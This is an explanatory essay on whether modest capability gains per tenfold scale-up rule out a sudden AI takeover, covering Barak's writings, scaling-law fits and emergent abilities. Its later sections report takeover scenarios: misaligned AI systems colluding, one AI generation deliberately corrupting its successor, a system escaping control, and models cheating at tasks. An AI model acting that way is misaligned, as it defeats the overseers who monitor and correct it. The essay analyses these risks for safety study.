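# Gradual Capability Gains from Model Scaling and Whether Early AGI Could Suddenly Overpower Humanity

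## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI model ten times larger than another is only modestly more capable, so each new model is a small step beyond the models people already use. The first AI to match human workers would therefore arrive when many AIs almost as capable were already in use, so it could not suddenly overpower humanity.

This argument is part of a long dispute in AI safety, the study of how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers expect one system to leap far ahead of all others, which would give humanity only one chance to build it correctly. Others expect powerful AI to arrive in increments, with time to notice mistakes and fix them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, stated the point about model size in 2023, but he was writing about jobs. The conclusion about takeover comes from other writings and depends on several assumptions unrelated to model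 size.

### What "ten times larger" can mean

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The function contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Developers train the model by running it on a large body of text and gradually adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

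Loss is the error that training reduces. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to one in two would lower the loss to about 0.69. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to show how loss or task performance changes with model size, data or compute. Loss is a poor measure of usefulness, because a small drop in loss can leave a given skill unchanged or coincide with its first appearance. Researchers call a skill an emergent ability when performance stays near chance in smaller models and then rises above it in larger ones.

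Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Under this rule, the phrase "ten times larger" is ambiguous. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes ten times the compute. If the amount of text also grows tenfold, the compute rises a hundredfold, to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

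Developers make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute by increasing the amount of text along with the size of the model. *L16 LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides by Batra, Kira and Xu, gives the best ratio as about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times the compute to train, so ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters (the square root of ten).

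Many developers exceed the usual ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and the extra training pays for itself if millions of people use the model. The same slides give the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. That is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, some 93 times the usual ratio, so two models of the same size can differ more than ninetyfold in training compute.

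Algorithms also improve, and a better algorithm gets the same result with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a fixed reference year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP today counts as 3 × 10^24. A tenfold step may therefore be in model size, training compute or effective compute, and a finding about one of these needs to be converted before it supports a claim about another.

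### Barak's essay on AI and jobs

Barak is the Catalyst professor of computer science at Harvard and a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, where he works on AI safety and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. In *The shape of AGI* (2023), he considers what form advanced AI will take and how it will affect the economy, leaving aside its risks and when it will arrive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most remote intellectual work at least about as well as a typical human worker. Barak defines it similarly, as a system that performs most tasks at an above-median level in most current jobs that people can do remotely.

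He begins with a drawing, which he calls a cartoon, of capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In symbols (the notation is not his):

capability = a + b × log10(compute).

Each tenfold increase in compute raises capability by b, whatever the model's starting level, and each doubling raises it by about 0.3b. Barak estimates that the compute available for a given sum of money grows exponentially, increasing tenfold every five to ten years when algorithmic progress is included. Since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, capability rises steadily with time and eventually passes any given level, including AGI. Barak allows that developers might run out of training data, which would flatten the line, or that AI might start to improve AI, which would bend it upward. His baseline is that self-improvement speeds up the growth of effective compute, which makes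 the line steeper but keeps it straight.

Barak thinks a model of size 2X or even 10X would have a "relatively modest advantage" over one of size X, because capability follows the logarithm of compute. His main evidence is the overlap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he takes to differ about a hundredfold in training compute. He is responding to the worry that if a model of size X does a job like a novice, one of size 2X or 4X will do it better than any human. That worry comes from chess and Go, where programs that had reached novice level soon beat everyone.

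Logarithmic growth alone does not show that the gains from scaling are modest. It means only that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. If b were the distance from novice to master, capability would still grow with the logarithm of compute, but each tenfold step would be a large gain. Whether the gains are modest depends on the slope, and Barak himself describes the numbers behind his capability graph as very uncertain.

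It is also unclear which tenfold step he means. His formula uses compute, but his "2X" and "10X" describe the size of the model. If the training text stays fixed, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute and gains b. If the text grows in proportion, the model needs a hundred times the compute and gains 2b. The same slip affects his timing. He writes that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, should deliver a model twice the size for the same money within two years. If the training text doubles too, the model needs four times the compute, so the wait is four years. Both figures assume constant spending, and a company willing to spend more would not have to wait.

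Barak argues that emergent abilities are compatible with steady gains. A skill that appears past some threshold still develops over a logarithmic scale, perhaps a couple of tenfold increases in compute. Real jobs also combine many skills, which he illustrates by averaging five S-shaped curves that start to rise at random points. The average rises gently.

The averaging works if the thresholds are far apart and the job tolerates weakness in some of its parts. Some tasks don't tolerate it. For example, if an operation has five stages that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each stage half the time completes the operation about 3 percent of the time. If its success rate at each stage rises to 90 percent, it completes the operation about 59 percent of the time. Its average skill has less than doubled, but its success rate for the whole operation has risen about nineteenfold. Seizing power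 against everyone else's opposition is probably closer to this kind of operation than to ordinary office work.

Barak's other reason for doubting that AI will go quickly from novice to master is that its skills are uneven. No single number measures general intelligence, or even the intelligence needed for one job. A model that performs at half the human level overall will be better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and scaling it up will improve its skills by different amounts. GPT-4 scored above the median on many school-leaving exams but lost at tic-tac-toe without noticing. Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, lost and declared a draw. These models date from 2023, and their lapses tell us little about current ones. Barak's broader conclusion, which is more likely to hold up, is that AI will pass human level in one skill long before it does so in another, so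 there is no single moment at which it goes from human to superhuman. He expects AI and human workers to remain incomparable for a long time after AGI, possibly longer than it takes to reach AGI.

A reader of the essay objected that scale also unlocks skills that improve other skills, such as reasoning in steps or using software tools. The reader's example was MATH, a set of competition problems. Researchers estimated in 2021 that reaching 40 percent on it through scaling alone would take 10^35 parameters, but by 2023, GPT-4 had reached 73 percent using step-by-step reasoning and a code interpreter. Barak replied that he expected such inventions, and that progress would fall below the curve without them. He wrote that they make capability grow faster over time than hardware alone would imply, but don't necessarily change the shape of the graph. That's a fair answer, but if every new method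 counts as part of the trend, the trend is no longer about model size, and it becomes hard to say what observation would count against it.

The essay ends by discussing work. Barak expects firms to reorganise around what AI does well, and he expects a long delay between a demonstration that handles 90 percent of a job and wide use in that job. He cites a finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. These observations don't apply to takeover, because the regulation, customer trust and consequences of errors that slow an employer who wants to replace a translator would do much less to slow an AI system that acts without anyone's permission.

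### From small steps to no takeover

The inference about takeover grew out of an older debate over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The fear in that debate is that an AI better than people at designing AI will build a better one, which will build a better one still. Researchers who expect continuous progress reply that a machine far beyond human level will have predecessors slightly above that level, and those will have predecessors slightly below it. They argue that the most capable machine will therefore have to contend with humanity and all the earlier machines, and will have only a small edge over them combined.

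By 2019 they had concluded from this that if every system is only slightly better than earlier ones, including those used to monitor it, developers can catch a system that turns against them, shut it down and repair the next. A failure would be more like a botched product launch than a takeover. But if one system could jump far ahead, developers would have to get its goals right before switching it on.

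Continuous progress is progress in line with what the past trend would have predicted, and it can be very fast. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, produced crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018, a series of small improvements had led to successors whose faces could nearly pass for photographs. The older label for this kind of path, "slow takeoff", has caused a lot of confusion. The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to using "slow" for something that may be quicker than "fast", and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". A smooth takeoff may be quicker because, if AI speeds up research well before it reaches human level, AGI arrives earlier than it would if all the acceleration waited for a single breakthrough.

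In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak predicted that there would be no discrete "AGI moment" and that people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, much as economists declare recessions. He also argued that the harm a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to others. That September he responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line between present AI and superintelligence, although the evidence so far shows continuous growth. He argued that as AI becomes more powerful, a society that uses it also becomes better at defending itself and at researching how to control AI. He wrote that systems would not go "from cheerful assistants to world destroyers in a heartbeat",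 and that lesser accidents would come first. Yudkowsky disputes that lessons from those accidents would carry over to a system able to overpower humanity.

In cybersecurity, Barak expects AI to reach the level of a top human expert of 2025, later that of a top hacking team, and later still that of the most capable state, with appreciable gaps between these stages and defenders who also have AI. Here the claim about the size of each step becomes a claim about time, which the 2023 formula alone cannot settle. Barak has also changed his description of the trend. In 2023 he drew a straight line, but *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential improvement that might be starting to bend upward. Both descriptions can be right, because the length of the tasks that AI completes can grow exponentially while its logarithm rises in a straight line. But whether the latest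 step looks modest then depends on whether one plots the length or its logarithm.

OpenAI has officially adopted the continuous view. Its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's earlier view of AGI as a sudden moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use because of that view. It now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", and releases systems step by step so that it can learn from each one and society can adapt. It considers deployment an aid to safety. But OpenAI makes money by deploying models, and its statement of belief adds little evidence on how large the steps are. OpenAI also concedes that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

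### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. A tenfold step in scale brings only a modest gain in capability.
2. When a new system appears, others nearly as capable are already in use.
3. Most of those other systems work for people and will not side with the newcomer.
4. Enough time passes between steps for people to put the current systems to work in defence and to learn from their failures.

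Therefore no new system can suddenly overpower humanity.

Barak's 2023 essay supplies the claim about modest gains but none of the later claims in the list. This matters because small steps can add up to a large lead. On his formula, the gap between two systems is b times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their compute. A developer with ten times its rivals' effective compute leads by b, and one with a thousand times as much leads by 3b. If one developer takes three modest steps before anyone else takes the first, its rivals are not near-equals. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else is known as a decisive strategic advantage. The formula also compares only single models, whereas a company with enough hardware can run a great many copies of its model at once.

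Even if capabilities grow in modest steps and rival systems stay close to one another, the argument fails if those systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend, and if they act together. Barak accepts this. In the discussion under his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, he agreed that if AI systems were deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could quite possibly reach human extinction. He is reassured that current models fail by botching the task or cheating at it, and he sees no significant sign of them colluding to pursue an aim of their own, which is why developers can use one model to watch another. His observation covers the models of early and mid 2026, and he says researchers have to keep checking it.

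Barak's most recent statement of the position, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), shows that gradual progress is far from guaranteeing safety. It compares two stories of AI takeover. In the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, a single system called Sable develops its own goals, escapes and takes over. In *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, but the generations become less trustworthy until one deliberately corrupts its successor. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden jump in capability. He considers it less likely than he once might have, and he expects warning signs, but he doesn't rule it out. He also thinks misalignment will probably shrink or grow from one generation to the next rather than stay level, and that developers can make it shrink if they invest enough in doing so.

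## How prediction error falls as models grow

Loss is a good first test of the claim that a tenfold increase in scale brings only a modest gain, because researchers have measured it in hundreds of models trained for that purpose. They can say fairly precisely how much a tenfold increase lowers loss, but it is much harder to say how much that reduction matters.

In a scaling experiment, researchers train many small models with the same design and the same kind of text, varying only the number of parameters and the amount of text. They fit a curve to the models' losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* explains that the method typically requires a single family of models with the same architecture and the same mix of training text, so a curve fitted to one family may not accurately predict the loss of another.

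Within a model family, loss predictions can be very accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from a team that publishes its training runs, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the model's training run and came within 0.2 percent of its final loss. If loss changed unpredictably with scale, a forecast across that gap in compute should have failed.

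### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) established the method for modern language models. The researchers trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law, which means that each time the size grew by a given factor, the loss fell by a constant factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. A tenfold increase in compute, allocated optimally, multiplies it by 0.89. The shape of the network had little effect, and a model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

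That law would let loss fall to zero, which can't happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data, but they noticed that their equations contradicted each other at larger scales. They estimated that the trend would break at or before about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that developers spend extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they were to use about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Many developers followed this advice, and by 2022 several models with well over 100 billion parameters had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens each.

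Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and three analyses of the results all indicated that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. The first analysis took the lowest loss that any run had reached for each amount of compute, the second looked for the best model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and the third fitted a formula to all the final losses.

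Part of the disagreement came from how training was scheduled. During training, a model's parameters change in steps that shrink on a preset schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured loss partway through a run, the steps were still too large and the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short training runs look less effective than they were and skewed the comparison between adding text and adding parameters.

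Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size at 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large standard collection.

### The formula and a worked example

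The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The reducible loss, L − E, is the part that more scale can remove.

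The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, ten times the parameters divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and ten times the text divides the data term by about 1.9. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.18 + 0.31 = 2.18.

Of that total, about 0.49 is reducible.

These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted those points badly for two reasons. The original authors had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical amount of text, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed.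 The published uncertainty was also implausibly small, since estimates that precise would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The re-fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These constants imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with the other two analyses and with Chinchilla itself, whereas the old constants implied about 70. The new constants are uncertain too; the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value.

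The table applies both sets of constants to the same starting model. The share removed is always measured against that model's reducible loss.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Share removed | Loss, re-fitted constants | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | – | 2.17 | – |
| Ten times the size, same text (10 times the compute) | 70 billion | 140 billion | 2.08 | 20% | 2.07 | 28% |
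| Ten times the compute, split evenly | 22 billion | 443 billion | 2.04 | 29% | 2.05 | 34% |
| Ten times the size and the text (100 times the compute) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 50% | 1.97 | 56% |

The last model in the table has the size and training text of Chinchilla. The published constants give a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which has four times as many parameters.

Under the published constants, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by a modest-looking amount, less than 7 percent, but removes nearly a third of the loss that scaling can remove. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 11 percent to 13 percent, and to 14 percent with a hundred times the compute.

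The two sets of constants give losses within 0.04 of each other throughout the table, but they imply different limits on further improvement. If model size and training text both increase another tenfold, the published constants predict a loss of 1.81, which is roughly the lowest loss any model could reach under the re-fitted constants. The formula is therefore fairly reliable for predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase, but poor at predicting where improvement stops.

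### Limits that later work has found

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law "a local empirical model" because different ranges of scale can have different slopes. *Skaling* (2026) reports that, on one published set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far beyond the fitted runs as among them. When the formula was fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the runs, the far error was about four times as large. The paper's own formula, which borrows from both Kaplan and Chinchilla, cut the far error by more than four-fifths when fitted to the subset, but barely reduced it when fitted to the full set.

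The supply of text is a more practical limit. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) counts distinct tokens separately from tokens processed, and notes that the two were always equal in the Chinchilla runs, so those runs provide no evidence about repeated text. Under the published constants, if a developer had only the starting model's 140 billion training tokens and went through them once, even an infinitely large model would remove only 37 percent of the reducible loss, because the data term would not shrink.

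Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but repeated tokens teach it less than new ones, and it begins to memorise. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, expect repeated training on the same text to become more common because compute is growing faster than the stock of good text. They trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens and found that running the same block of layers several times in a row, which adds depth but no parameters, reduced memorisation. Models trained this way matched the best loss of a well-tuned standard model with 2.2 times less compute.

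The main result of Chen and colleagues is that some designs change the exponent, making the curve of loss against compute steeper, so they save a larger fraction of compute at larger scales. Most researchers had assumed that a better architecture only lowers the curve, saving the same fraction at every scale. The most effective design starts with a shallower network and adds layers partway through training. It matched a standard model's loss with 1.55 times less compute at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Chen and colleagues project a saving of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP.

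The projection extends more than 8,000 times past the largest run, so the fitted curve may not be reliable there. Even if it holds, a 2.7-fold saving equals less than half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. But the result does show that the exponents depend on how models are built, so a better method could increase the improvement from each tenfold increase in scale.

### Power laws and Barak's logarithm

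Under Barak's rule, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, whereas under a power law it removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above the floor. The two rules would conflict if capability meant the fall in loss. With the published constants and an even split of compute, the first four tenfold steps from the starting model lower the loss by 0.145, 0.102, 0.072 and 0.051. A logarithmic rule with the same first step would lower the loss by 0.145 each time and take it below the floor during the fourth step.

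Over short ranges, the difference is hard to see. A straight line between the two ends of a tenfold range of compute stays within about 0.006 of the power law, which is less than the 0.01 precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart. The gap reaches about 0.02 over a hundredfold range and about 0.04 over a thousandfold range. The hundredfold step that Barak estimated between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore too short to distinguish the two rules clearly. Kaplan's law bends more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute brings an improvement only 11 percent smaller than the one before, so it would look like a logarithm over a longer range.

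However, Barak never equates capability with the fall in loss, and with another choice of unit the conflict disappears. Write R for the reducible loss and C for compute. The power law is then approximately

R = k × C^(−γ),

where k is a constant and γ is about 0.15 in the worked example. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−log10(R) = −log10(k) + γ × log10(C).

This is Barak's formula, with −log10(R) as the measure of capability and γ as the gain from each tenfold step. If capability were instead 1/R, each tenfold step would multiply it by about 1.4, so the gains would keep growing. The same measurements can therefore show shrinking, equal or growing gains depending on the unit, and we can't tell from the loss data which unit is right for judging a threat.

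Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar rule in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". His list of resources includes the compute used to run the model, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out. He doesn't define a unit of intelligence.

### What a fall in loss leaves open

Loss is an average over all tokens, so learning a rare skill barely changes it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a particular skill, and scaling up the model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Marin's forecasting error of 0.2 percent would be 0.004 on a loss of about 2, so an equally accurate forecast could leave out almost all of the drop from the new skill.

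Loss values aren't comparable between laboratories either. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their laws depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. They also warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", much as one can't tell from steady economic growth which technologies are behind it. They suggested that when loss is near its lower limit, even a small further drop might mean a large improvement in what the model can do.

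Gopher and Chinchilla show how uneven the effects can be. Their losses differ by only about 0.06 under the formula, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on a broad set of exams, did worse in college mathematics and formal logic, and produced about as much toxic text. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* argues more generally that even when researchers extrapolate a trend successfully, it is unclear how the trend changes behaviour.

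Barak described the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as closer to the gap between a high-school student and a college student than to the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the reducible loss, but no one could have derived either comparison from that figure. Barak had to look at how the two models did on exams and test questions.

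## How task performance changes with model size

A skill can appear suddenly even as loss falls steadily, so researchers also measure how scores on particular tasks change with scale. The argument from modest steps holds only if those scores usually rise gradually, at least for skills that would matter in a struggle for power.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022, many abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models got larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered dozens of cases from published results and argued that nobody could have predicted these emergent abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

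Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on three-digit addition over several tenfold increases in training compute, then did far better at 2 × 10^22 FLOP and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored well above chance.

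The hardest case for the modest-steps view to explain is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands a word's meaning in a given sentence. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested a different design. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of the same general kind, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance without the redesign. The larger PaLM used only about eight times the training compute of the smaller one, so a skill that had seemed out of reach appeared within a single tenfold increase in compute.

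Some training methods also began to work only at a certain size. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and began to help only at around 10^23 FLOP of training compute. But another team soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that better data or training can lower the scale at which an ability first appears.

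### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets credit with probability p^5, which stays near zero while p improves a great deal.

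The table shows this for an imaginary family of models in which each tenfold increase in size halves the loss on each digit. The size term in the Chinchilla formula shrinks at about the same rate.

| Model size | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
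| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |

As models grow, the number of wrong digits in their sums falls from the start, while the share of perfect answers looks flat and then climbs. A short test makes the flat part look flatter. On 100 sums, the smallest model would probably get none right and the next about two, so both would seem unable to add. On 10,000 sums, they would get about 3 and 183 right, and the improvement would be obvious. Large gaps in size between the available models can also make a gradual climb look like a leap. At the time, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to only four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

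Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they re-marked the same answers by counting how many digits needed correcting, the jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests vanished when they scored the model's probabilities directly. They also produced apparent emergent abilities in image-recognition networks by requiring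 a network to classify several images correctly in a row.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They measured loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still at chance, but the loss didn't predict the scale at which scores would start to rise. They also thought the lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. The 2023 paper explains how a jump can occur on a single multiple-choice question, since the probability of the correct option can rise slowly for a long time before it overtakes the others. But the average score on a whole test jumps only if models start getting many questions right at about the same scale, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why that would happen.

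The dispute continues in a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which denies that the abilities disappear under other metrics and calls the 2023 paper's numerical threshold for emergence strict. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

For judging danger, the relevant score is whether the whole answer is correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums would get almost nothing from the first model in the table and a good deal from the last. Scoring by digits doesn't make that change any smaller, but it does show that the change is coming, provided somebody has picked the right task and measures it finely enough.

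### Forecasting test scores

If skills grow smoothly under the surface, researchers should be able to forecast the scores of large models from those of small ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report the best results so far. At Apple, they ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula

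−log Q = A / C^α,

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. They used runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, and missed by 2 percentage points on average. The error was only half a point on a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

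The formula is equivalent to Q = exp(−A / C^α), which has the same shape as the last column of the table above. A score can therefore follow a reliable law and still climb steeply, so being able to forecast it is no evidence that it rises in small steps.

The forecasts also cover only a 6.7-fold increase in compute. OpenAI extrapolated further with GPT-4, as Krajewski and colleagues note, forecasting its average pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, though individual problems didn't always follow the trend. More importantly, the Apple team left out every run that scored within 5 points of guessing, because those scores were too noisy to fit. Their method therefore predicts how a skill will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. They acknowledge that forecasts are reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task.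 The training text also matters, since their models stayed at chance in mathematics and programming when trained only on general web text.

Performance looks less predictable across a less selective set of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores rose in a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the loss, on only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell for one group's models but improved steadily for another's, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer options.

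The two results conflict less than they seem to. A sudden breakthrough counts as a failure if the forecaster expects a straight line, but an S-shaped formula like Apple's may fit it. Apple also trained all its models with one recipe, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho had to work with other people's training runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) offer another reason for the noise. They found that small models are very sensitive to training settings, such as how fast the parameters change. They couldn't reliably estimate a scaling law for loss with 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They argue that this problem carries over to forecasts of task scores and gets worse there. They accept that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. They also rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have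 the same capabilities at the same loss, whatever their size or design. If that holds, loss determines what a model trained on that data can do, but researchers still have to find out which skills come with which loss.

A further complication is that developers give finished products more training after the models have learned to predict text. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of publicly downloadable models to estimate the score that 98 percent of models do not exceed at each amount of initial training compute. This score followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, with each period lasting about three months after mid-2024. On four of six benchmarks, covering knowledge and several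 kinds of reasoning, the share of new models under the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On hard competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The tests stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so they do not show whether the forecasts hold at larger scales.

Their mathematics result shows that model size can be a poor guide to performance, because better methods can greatly improve models without making them larger. By their estimate, the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3 percent on the hardest competition problems in 2022 to 94 percent in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that depends more on knowledge, models of that size improved only from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear lead.

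### Averaging and chaining

In *The shape of AGI*, Barak responds to emergence by arguing that performance on a job that requires many skills improves gradually even if each skill appears fairly abruptly. Whether he is right depends on how the skills combine.

In a hypothetical example, five skills each rise from 10 to 90 percent reliability over a tenfold increase in compute, and their midpoints are spaced a tenfold increase apart. The result of one activity is the average of the five, as when a worker spends equal time on five separate duties. Another activity produces nothing unless all five succeed.

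| Compute, relative to the first skill's midpoint | Average of the five skills | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | near 0 |
| 10 | 30% | near 0 |
| 100 | 50% | near 0 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 49% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The average rises 20 points with almost every step, as Barak expects. Performance on the combined task rises from 0.6 to 49 percent in the single step when the model acquires the last skill. Someone tracking only the average would have seen nothing unusual at that step.

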